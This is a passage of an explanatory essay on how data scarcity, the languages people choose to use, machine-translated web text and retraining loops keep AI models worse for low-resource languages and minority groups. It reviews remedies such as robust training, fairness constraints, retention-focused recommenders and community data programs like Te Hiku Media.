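A language's share also depends on what one counts. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts websites, and W3Techs' *Usage of Hindi as content language broken down by site elements* (2026) adds a figure for Hindi. *Apertus* (2025), a paper on an open language model, counts documents in a large collection of non-English web text:

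| Language | Share of websites | Share of non-English documents |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 6.0% | 8.9% |
| Japanese | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Russian | 3.4% | 13.3% |
| Chinese | 1.3% | 12.7% |
| Arabic | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Hindi | under 0.1% | 0.45% |

Chinese looks small in one column and large in the other because websites range from one page to millions. Hindi is very small in both, although it has hundreds of millions of speakers.

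The argument requires a growing gap, but these shares have hardly changed. In the year to August 2026, English went from 49.2% of websites to 49.5%, Chinese from 1.1% to 1.3%, and Bengali from just under 0.1% to 0.1%. *Lost in Translation* (2023), a report on how language models handle content in languages other than English, described the gap in raw text as growing exponentially. As with Rigney's two savers, that gap can grow while shares stay the same, if text in every language grows at the same percentage rate. Data is very unequal, but one year of figures gives no sign that small languages are losing their share of it.

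The text available in small languages often comes from a narrow range of sources. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes the collection in the table's last column, which covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. For 70% of these combinations, more than half of the documents came from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, mostly the Bible. A model can learn a lot of grammar from scripture, but not how people discuss everyday matters such as a phone contract.

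Developers also need a model to find the text. The automatic language identifier they use to sort web pages makes more mistakes with languages for which it had few training examples. *Lost in Translation* cites research from 2020 in which text in many low-resource languages had the wrong label about 95% of the time, and calls this "a circular problem." This loop can run without any users. It may keep a language short of usable text for years, but it widens the gap only if identifiers for large languages keep improving faster than those for small ones.

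### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Early chatbots were much worse in small languages. According to *Nsanku* (2026), a study of translation for Ghanaian languages, Robinson and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 204 languages and found that it translated worse than conventional systems in 84.1% of them. It beat NLLB, a translation model designed to cover many small languages, in 47% of high-resource languages but only 6% of low-resource ones.

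Translation has improved a great deal since then. *M-GATE* (2026), which tested 82 model configurations, found that the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages narrows from one release to the next. The average score on low-resource translation rose from about 0.33 for the earliest models to 0.51, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. The trend compares different models from different companies, so it doesn't show how any one product changed.

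Japanese is a good example of a language that has caught up. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives scores for three OpenAI models on two tests of general knowledge, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. The last column divides the share of wrong answers in Japanese by the share in English:

| Test and model | English | Japanese | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
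| MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 70% | 50% | 20 | 1.7 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o (2024) | 89% | 80% | 9 | 1.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o (2024) | 75% | 69% | 6 | 1.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-5 (2025) | 85% | 87% | −2 | 0.9 |

Between the first two models, the gap between Japanese and English more than halved, but Japanese users went from getting 1.7 times as many wrong answers as English users to 1.8 times as many. With GPT-5, the gap disappeared by either measure. But Japanese has the fourth-largest share of websites, so we can infer little about Gujarati from its progress.

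Models still perform worse in smaller languages. *Left Behind* (2026) found that models scored 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested how well models understand evidence written in 16 other languages. Scores were on average 0.077 lower than in English, and the gap was generally wider for languages with fewer digital resources. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest English score, 0.489, and also the largest gap. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored lower in English but dropped less in other languages. A large gap can therefore partly reflect a high English score.

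*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that larger ones scored higher on general questions, but it found no reliable evidence that they had a smaller performance gap between English and other languages. If newer models have narrowed the gap in translation, better training data or methods may matter more than size.

A gap can also look small because a model is bad at everything being compared. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested models in 101 languages, both by examining the probabilities they assign to text and by asking them directly. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the difference in accuracy between these methods fell from 0.228 in the smallest model to 0.038 in the largest for the best-resourced languages. For the least-resourced languages, it was 0.035 in the smallest model and 0.047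 in the largest. The difference was small in these languages because accuracy was close to chance even with the better method. Larger models didn't help, because they had almost no data in these languages to learn from.

These results support the premise that less data leads to a worse model, but data isn't the only cause. *DEPART* (2026) found that observable features explain 79% of the gap between languages in understanding and 92% in reasoning. These features include the amount of data, script, language family, distance from other languages, and how closely a model's internal representations match those for English. A language with an unusual script and little text might still lag if it had more text.

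### Knowledge, speech and cost

Scores on translated questions can fail to measure the knowledge people need locally. *INCLUDE-2.0* tested models on questions about particular regions in both English and the original language. Each model answered between 9.3% and 57.5% of the questions correctly in English but incorrectly in the original language, so the models often had the fact but couldn't produce it in the language of the people it concerned. These failures were about as common on questions with no regional content, so most of the problem seems to come from the language itself, with a smaller additional gap in regional knowledge.

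Other failures don't show up as wrong answers. Massey University's *AI speaks English* profiles the computer scientist Surangika Ranathunga, who described a mathematics problem written by a model in which someone travels from Britain to Sri Lanka with Ceylon tea as a gift. Ceylon tea comes from Sri Lanka, but a test that checked only the arithmetic would count the problem as correct.

Progress in text may not carry over to speech, since Metzger and colleagues found that newer speech recognizers had done little to narrow the gap between accents. Speech matters most where many people can't read. Misra and colleagues note that low literacy can keep people from using AI even in countries where AI handles the official language well.

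A language model can also cost more to use in a small language. The model processes text in pieces called tokens, which developers usually choose by how often strings of characters occur in a sample of text. A common English word typically gets its own token, while a word in a small language may be split into several. Suppose a question and its answer take 500 tokens in English and 1,500 in another language. A business that pays by the token would pay three times as much for the exchange in the second language. The model would also be slower to answer, and the longest document it could handle would be a third as long.

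This is a disadvantage even if the answers are equally good, and it persists when token prices fall because the ratio stays at three to one. It may also affect quality, since *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* lists efficient tokenization among the things that tend to go with a language's digital resources. Developers can reduce the cost by choosing tokens from a more balanced sample.

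### Who uses AI, and in which language

People use AI less in countries where low-resource languages dominate, but poverty explains most of the difference. Misra and colleagues estimated that 9.9% of working-age people in these countries used AI in 2025, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. After they adjusted for income, electricity, internet access and age, the gap fell from 11.4 percentage points to 2.1. Closing the remaining gap would still raise the number of users in these countries by about a fifth.

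Even this smaller effect is uncertain, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.8 points. Two of the four statistical methods gave ranges that just included zero. Few countries with well-resourced languages resemble the poorest countries in other ways, so after weighting, the comparison relied on the equivalent of about 21 countries.

The researchers also had to give each country a single dominant language. They classed Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as high-resource, although many people there mainly speak languages with little digital text. They classed Benin as high-resource and Côte d'Ivoire as low-resource, even though French is the official language of both. Random mistakes of this kind would tend to hide a real effect of language.

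Between 2024 and 2025, use rose from 8.5% to 9.9% in the low-resource countries and from 17.2% to 21.3% elsewhere. The raw gap grew, but Misra and colleagues found no significant change in the part of it linked to language. One year is too short to tell whether that part is growing.

Microsoft's more recent figures show that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South used AI in the first quarter of 2026. The gap grew from 9.8 points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1, but the ratio barely changed, from 1.75 to 1.79. About 90% of people in the North have internet access, compared with 66% in the South. Among people online, AI use is therefore roughly 31% in the North and 23% in the South. Adjusting for internet access in this way removes about two fifths of the gap, before considering language.

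All these estimates come from usage data that Microsoft collects from its own products and then adjusts. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) warns that this data is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

Microsoft attributes some of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to better local-language models. Since the first half of 2025, the share of people using AI has grown by 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan, compared with 18% worldwide. But new national policies also took effect in Japan. The share also grew by 32% in Mongolia and 26% in Kazakhstan, even though *Left Behind* found that models still do much worse in those countries' languages. It grew by 31% in Laos, which Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* had singled out as a country where language held back use. Perhaps the models had become good enough to be useful, and people may also have been using another language.

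In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) examined which languages people used in 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot. The conversations came from 54,841 people between April and September 2024. English was more common in Asia and Africa than the number of English speakers there would suggest, and generally less common than expected in Europe and the Americas.

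They then compared how often people used each language to models' average score in that language on a multilingual test. People used languages that scored below about 65, even widely spoken ones such as Arabic, less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that score, use tended to rise with the score. African languages, which averaged 41 on the test, were almost absent.

A Swahili speaker who asks questions in English remains a user but supplies no Swahili, like the people who imitated a voice assistant's accent. The study can't establish that poor performance caused the switch. It included only people who had at least five conversations, which leaves out anyone who tried the chatbot in their own language and gave up before then. Early adopters may also be unusually good at English, and people may prefer it for schoolwork, the main use in most countries.

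So language plausibly affects whether people use AI at all, but the effect is probably modest. There is stronger evidence that it affects which language they use when they do. It is less clear how much this matters for the next model, which will be trained mainly on web pages rather than chatbot conversations.

### Machine-translated text on the web

A poor model can affect web text more directly if people publish what it writes. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) assembled 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, each sentence with at least one translation elsewhere on the web. Of these sentences, 57.1% belonged to sets of translations in three or more languages. Only 9.4% of English sentences had any translation, so the 57.1% figure doesn't mean that 57.1% of the web is machine translated.

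Small languages had much more of this material. A translated sentence belonged to a set covering four languages on average if it was in one of the ten largest languages, and 8.6 if it was in one of the ten smallest. Sentences that appeared in eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic measure of translation quality than sentences that appeared in two. They were also shorter and more predictable, and many came from low-effort articles on topics such as tips for new boat owners. Thompson and colleagues concluded that websites were probably producing cheap articles in English and translating them by machine to earn advertising money.

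The crawls date from 2017 to 2020, before modern chatbots, and newer translations are probably better. The study also covered only languages that translation software supported at the time. This kind of pollution occurs only in languages that a program can write but writes badly.

Developers can try to filter out such text. The builders of another web collection told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules targeting common translation plug-ins removed most of the translated text they had gathered in low-resource languages. But *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) notes that detectors trained on one subject or translation system often fail on others, particularly in low-resource languages. A shortage of data in a language can therefore make the available data harder to clean.

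Small editions of Wikipedia are especially exposed to machine-translated text, because a few people with a translation program can produce more text than all the fluent editors combined. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 articles across many editions for signs of bots or Wikipedia's own translation tool. It flagged 13.3% overall and 41.5% of the 106 articles in Swahili, compared with 7% or less in most European languages. A flagged article may still be good, since a person may have corrected the translation carefully, and bots often make only small edits.

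The Greenlandic edition was in much worse condition. In Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), a member of the committee that accepted a proposal to close it explains why. Greenlandic is an official language with about 60,000 speakers, but in two decades only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental translators had produced some of the text, and tools such as Google Translate had produced more, which was often "nonsense that could misrepresent the language." The only active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had to keep finding and deleting it.

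This shows that bad machine text can take over a small language's public record, but the committee member's account doesn't suggest that the text drove speakers away. The edition had never had a viable community, even before the machine text appeared, and people in Greenland seemed to dislike the project. Closing the edition removed a source of bad examples, although copies may survive in older training collections.

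How much worse the next model gets depends on the rest of its training data. In most of the languages *FineWeb2* covers, Wikipedia supplies only a small fraction of the text. Taori and Hashimoto's analysis suggests that a steady supply of new human text would limit the damage, but a language like Greenlandic lacks that supply. None of these studies trained successive models on a small language's web text to see whether machine translations made the later ones worse. There is good evidence that poor models add poor text, but it is still a guess that this text has widened the gap between languages.

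### Falling shares and better models

A small language can benefit even if its share of the data falls. A model may need a certain amount of Swahili rather than a certain percentage, and it can transfer much of what it learns from larger languages. The similar failure rates on regional and general questions in *INCLUDE-2.0* are encouraging in this respect. If a model already has the answer in English, developers need to teach it enough Swahili to express that answer, rather than find a Swahili document that contains it.

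The translation results in *M-GATE* fit this view. Scores in low-resource languages rose sharply while about half the web remained in English. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) extends machine translation to 1,600 languages, far more than have much text online. Good translation also lets people read material that nobody has written in their language, and it makes new machine-translated pages less harmful as training data.

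But transfer works unevenly. In *Left Behind*, it helped some models but did little for those that already reasoned through English. The only model designed to cover many languages did worst in the languages it was supposed to support, producing a related but wrong language. About 5,400 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages are also outside the 1,600. The evidence points toward a shrinking gap for languages with a moderate amount of text, at least in translation. Performance in the smallest languages may stay near zero while it improves in others, though, which would widen the gap even if speakers didn't change their behavior.

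When a model gets better at a language, people could write more in that language or less. Ranathunga expects people to shift toward the languages that AI supports best, which would eventually weaken the others. If so, improving a model's Sinhala should encourage people to keep using Sinhala. But it would also make it easier for them to publish machine-generated Sinhala text instead of writing it themselves. Daepp and Slaughter suggest using the release of improved models as a natural experiment, comparing how much people use a language before and after a model gets better at it. Researchers could extend this by measuring how much new text people write in the language themselves and testing whether that text improves the next model.

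## Ways to interrupt the loop and their costs

The loop needs all four premises, so breaking any one of them stops it. Earlier sections described remedies for particular settings, such as lending to some uncertain applicants to see who repays, sampling synthetic data more evenly, and changing what hospitals optimize when they train a model together. A developer can also change how the model learns from a small group's data, try to stop badly served people from leaving, or collect training data from people who don't use the product.

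### Training for the worst plausible mix of people

The first premise is that less data leads to a worse model. One reason is that average-loss training gives a small group little weight. Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, instead minimizes the loss under the worst mix of people within some limit. Hashimoto and colleagues proposed it as a remedy for the loop because the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. The developer only has to choose the size of the smallest group to protect, say 10% of users. Training then minimizes

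robust loss = C × √(mean of (loss − η)²) + η

where any example with a loss below the threshold η counts as zero inside the mean. The model therefore learns only from people it serves worse than η, and the worst-served count most because of the square. The constant C gets larger as the group to protect gets smaller.

Suppose that the ideal prediction is −1 for 90% of users and +1 for the other 10%, and the loss is the squared error:

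| Training | Prediction | Majority loss | Minority loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | −0.80 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| Robust, with η fixed at 0.5 | −0.19 | 0.65 | 1.42 | 0.73 |
| Worst mix, protecting any group of 10% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the limit is loose enough to allow a mix consisting entirely of either group, so the model does best by treating them equally. The minority's loss falls by more than two thirds, but the mean loss nearly triples.

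Robust training also weakens the loop. With two groups of equal size at −1 and +1, average-loss training made a small difference in their numbers grow by about 10% per round. If robust training keeps the prediction at zero when the group sizes change, retraining no longer favors the larger group. The difference then persists only through the 37% of users who stay, so a lead of 200 users shrinks to about 74 in one round.

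In the simulation where average-loss training eventually drove away almost everyone in one group, robust training kept the model about 80% accurate for the minority. In the autocomplete study, robust training raised simulated retention among people writing African American English from 70% to 85% and their median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. Both figures fell slightly for people writing standard American English.

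### When a high loss is just an error

Robust training gives extra weight to examples with high loss, whether the cause is a model that serves someone badly, a wrong transcript or nonsense uploaded on purpose. Hashimoto and colleagues raised this objection to their own method, and left open whether any method could both protect unknown groups and resist bad data. They also advised against using theirs for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not be the ones who have suffered discrimination.

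*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested the objection on records of criminal defendants, using them to predict who would reoffend within two years. Robust training was less accurate than average-loss training, and its accuracy fluctuated. The researchers then removed the 1,000 training records that an ordinary model found hardest to fit, about a fifth of the total, and robust training became accurate and stable. When they randomly reversed 20% of the remaining labels, average-loss training lost only a little accuracy, while robust training became unstable again and much less accurate.

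Their remedy is to ignore a small fraction of the examples with the highest losses and apply robust training to the rest. They tested it on the defendants' records, on photographs of celebrities and on online comments. These are the results for the version of DRO that Hashimoto and colleagues used:

| Data and measure | Average loss | Robust | Robust, ignoring the highest losses |
|---|---|---|---|
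| Defendants, worst-off group | 68.8% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| Defendants, average | 69.3% | 67.9% | 69.6% |
| Photographs, worst-off group | 53.9% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| Photographs, average | 95.0% | 83.9% | 82.2% |
| Comments, worst-off group | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.2% |
| Comments, average | 92.0% | 90.1% | 90.1% |

Robust training greatly helped the worst-off group in the photographs but lowered average accuracy by 11 points. Its effects in the other two cases were small. Ignoring the highest losses helped in all three cases, though the gain on the photographs was well within the margin of error.

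The method could also ignore much of a very small group. On the photographs, it worked best when it ignored 0.5% of the examples, and the smallest group made up only about 0.8%. Zhai and colleagues also needed group labels to decide which version of each model to keep, and found no satisfactory way to choose without them. So in practice the developer may still have to know who belongs to which group, at least for a test set.

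Later work treats the problem as unsolved for standard methods. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) describes robust training without group labels as inherently vulnerable to outliers. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) states that corrupted data unrelated to any demographic group can determine the worst case.

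Knowing the groups doesn't fully solve the problem, because losses may not be comparable between them. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained speech recognizers on sets of six languages, using a form of DRO that gives more weight to whichever language has the highest loss. This method raised the error on the worst-performing language in seven of 14 tests and the average error in all of them. One reason is that the standard loss for such recognizers grows with the length of a recording. Spanish had many long recordings, so it got a lot of extra weight although the models were already good at it.

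Bartelds and colleagues changed the method to compare similar amounts of audio and to stop one language from taking nearly all the weight. This reduced the worst language's error in all 14 tests and the average error in 13 of them. In the largest improvement, the worst language went from 97% of characters wrong to 51%, which still leaves a transcript that is not much use. Cantonese was the worst language both times.

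### Equal treatment in every round

The second premise is that a worse model brings in less data. A developer might try to prevent this by requiring the model to treat the groups equally each time they retrain it, but this works only if it equalizes whatever makes people leave.

Suppose an app listens to people cough and tells some of them to see a doctor. In group A, 50% of users need one, and in group B, 20% do. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the app can rank the people in each group perfectly by how ill they are. Users often leave if the app is wrong about them, so retention is 90% minus the error rate. The company then decides, in the name of fairness, that the app must send the same share of each group to a doctor:

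| Rule | Share sent to a doctor, A and B | Errors, A and B | Retention, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 50% and 20% | 0% and 0% | 90% and 90% |
| Same share for both, A slightly larger | 50% and 50% | 0% and 30% | 90% and 60% |

With the constraint, choosing the share that suits the larger group gives the lowest total error. If group A starts with 1,010 users and group B with 990, and 100 people join each group per round, B falls to 694, 516, 410 and 346 over four rounds, while A stays at about 1,000. A eventually becomes four times as large as B. Without the constraint, both groups would have settled at 1,000. If B had been slightly larger at the start, A would have shrunk instead.

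In this example, the error jumps to 30% at once and stays there. Zhang and colleagues proved that in a more general setting, under the same assumptions as their earlier result about group shares, the cutoffs move gradually toward what suits the growing group, so the other group's errors increase each round. This happens under several common fairness rules, including equal approval rates and equal false positive rates. The decline can be even faster if the model also changes the make-up of each group, for instance because the people it gets wrong leave first.

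They also proved that if errors drive people away, equalizing error rates keeps the groups' sizes in proportion to their arrivals. In the cough example, this rule would not have changed the cutoffs, because both error rates were already zero. But if one group is harder to diagnose, the company might only be able to equalize error rates by serving the other group worse. The company also needs to know why people leave, information it usually lacks.

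If a lender approves the same share of creditworthy people in each group, it may make more loans to people in the lower-scoring group who can't repay. Their defaults then lower the group's scores. De Pasquale and colleagues report that studies of hiring, lending and education have found that fairness constraints can help, harm or make no difference, depending on how people respond.

### Fairness penalties and repeated retraining

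Some methods add a penalty for unfairness to the training loss instead of imposing a strict rule. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, argue that common penalties can stop repeated retraining from settling down. Their example of a penalty on the variance between groups' losses shows only that the penalty can make the training loss non-convex, meaning that it no longer curves upward everywhere like a bowl. Their proof that retraining settles assumes a convex loss, so it doesn't cover this case, but retraining may still settle.

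In another example, repeated robust training never settles. The ideal predictions for two groups are +1 and −1, and each group grows when the prediction moves toward its ideal. The developer finds the worst mix of the groups for the current model, then fits the next model to that mix. The prediction alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 forever because the developer updates the mix and the model in turn. Solving for both together, as the definition of DRO requires, would give a prediction of 0 in the first round and every round after. The example shows a problem with a shortcut that developers may well take, but it doesn't show that the robust objective itself is unstable.

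Jin and colleagues propose a different penalty, the average of the groups' squared losses:

training loss = mean loss + ρ × (average of the groups' squared losses, weighted by their sizes)

Squaring makes a large loss count for disproportionately more, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. A proof shows that retraining with this penalty stabilizes if the data doesn't change too strongly in response to the model. A stronger penalty makes this condition harder to meet, so a developer may have to choose between a smaller gap between groups and a guarantee of stability. In tests on credit records and handwritten digits, stronger penalties reduced the gap, although the users' reactions were simulated. The guarantee didn't cover the small neural network used for the digits, and some of those runs fluctuated.

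### Keeping people directly

A company that mainly wants to keep its users could optimize for retention instead of fairness. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) did this with data from a large Japanese dating platform. People with few matches were much more likely to leave the next month, and the first few matches made the most difference. Recommending the most popular people produces many matches, but those matches go to users who already have plenty.

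One group of researchers developed a method that estimates how each user's chance of staying depends on matches, then recommends people where another match would most increase both sides' chances of staying. In their tests, it kept more users than methods that maximized matches or distributed exposure fairly. They argue that fair exposure improves retention only by luck, because people differ in how much attention they need to stay.

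For a music service, Shashidhar and colleagues recommend balancing the recommender's accuracy between mainstream and niche listeners, which is closer to ordinary fairness. This makes sense in their model because accuracy brings listeners back.

A serious drawback of optimizing retention to help badly served groups is that it gives the least to people who will stay anyway, such as customers whose bank answers the phone with a speech recognizer. Optimizing retention can also reward the wrong outcome, since someone who leaves a dating platform may have found a partner.

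### Deciding what data to collect

The third premise is that the developer retrains on whatever its users supply. The developer can avoid this by paying people for recordings or labels, whether or not they use its product. But more examples won't always help, so it should first find out what is missing.

A cheap test is to estimate the group's learning curve from subsets of its existing data. Here are invented results for two accents that have the same error today:

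| Recordings from the group | First accent | Second accent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 16% |
| 200 | 19% | 15.4% |
| 400 (all of them) | 15% | 15% |
| 800 (predicted) | 12% | 14.7% |

Another 400 recordings would be worth buying for the first accent but almost useless for the second. For the second, the company could ask fluent speakers to check a few hundred transcripts. If they find many mistakes, the company needs better labels and should also stop trusting its test results. If the transcripts are right, it could train a separate model on that accent alone. An improvement would suggest that the shared model is a compromise that suits other speakers better. Giving the accent more weight in training or using a more flexible model might fix this without new data. If the separate model does no better, the recordings may lack the necessary information. For example, cheap microphones may lose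 the sounds that distinguish certain words, in which case the company needs better microphones.

Collecting data once may not be enough. In the rule for gaps, suppose that *a* is 1.25 and a large purchase of recordings cuts the gap from 12 points to 4. If nothing else changes, the gap is back above 12 after five rounds. Holding it at 4 would take enough new data each round to reduce the gap by one point. If *a* is below one, the gap shrinks anyway and the purchase speeds this up. A company that doesn't know *a* should keep measuring the gap after the new data arrives.

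### Programs for low-resource languages

In September 2026, the Gates Foundation launched a coalition of 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, to collect language data on a very large scale. According to the foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are under-represented in AI will be able to use AI tools "in their own language and voice" within five years. The partners intend to build open datasets, turn them into working tools, track progress with tests, and protect privacy and consent.

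So far the coalition is mostly a plan. The joint statement sets no targets for hours of speech, error rates or any particular language. ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026) reports that the partners were still working out how to govern the coalition, although a secretariat will track each partner's commitments. The foundation had committed $1 billion to AI projects the week before, but that money is for health, education and farming.

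Google began funding Project Vaani before the coalition formed. The project aims to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district in India. Recording by district should capture dialects that a single national sample would miss. In the foundation's example of what can go wrong, a pregnant woman in Malawi says that her water has broken, and a model translates this as having "thrown away water."

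The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), one of the partners, has worked on the more basic question of how much data a language needs, and of what kind. CODI's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* announces a report on the "minimum viable dataset." The report gives communities a way to assess how well AI represents their language and what data different tools would require. A community might only want its language to be searchable online, which takes much less data than a chatbot does. CODI has delivered the framework but not yet the toolkit for applying it, and neither is a dataset.

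These programs could break the loop for languages with few speakers online, because they don't depend on people using a bad product. But the joint statement acknowledges that people also need electricity, cheap devices and an internet connection. Finding out whether the gap has narrowed will require repeated tests on ordinary speakers over several years.

### Who controls the recordings

Collecting data can burden or expose the people it is supposed to help. Recording and checking speech takes time, and a small language may have only a few fluent speakers to do it. A recording can identify the speaker, especially in a small community, and a speech recognizer that transcribes a dialect more accurately also makes the people who speak it easier to monitor. A company may then charge the community for a product built from its members' recordings.

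AI developers often use a community's language data without asking. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs the data-sharing platform Mozilla Data Collective, told the Associated Press that the "original sin" of many AI tools was training on language scraped from the internet. Her platform lets communities share data on terms they set.

A common reply to these objections is that the community should own the data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is the best-known example. In 2018, it ran a campaign asking people to read Māori phrases aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded roughly 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognizer and refused to give them to outside companies. It considers itself the data's guardian rather than its commercial owner, and its license requires that any use benefit Māori.

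This approach addresses consent and who profits, and trust in the broadcaster probably helps explain why so many people took part. But it conflicts with another aim of the new coalition, which is to make data open to every developer. The coalition also wants to respect "data sovereignty," a community's right to decide how others use its data. If a community keeps its recordings to itself, large commercial models may stay worse in its language, but releasing them under an open license means largely giving up control over what people build with them.

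A community with its own engineers can accept the first outcome and build the tools it wants. Many others have no equivalent of Te Hiku, so they may depend on outside developers to make their recordings useful. They could license the data to one developer at a time, for a stated purpose, and require that developer to report the model's error rate for their speakers. This would be slower than open release, and someone would have to negotiate and enforce each agreement.
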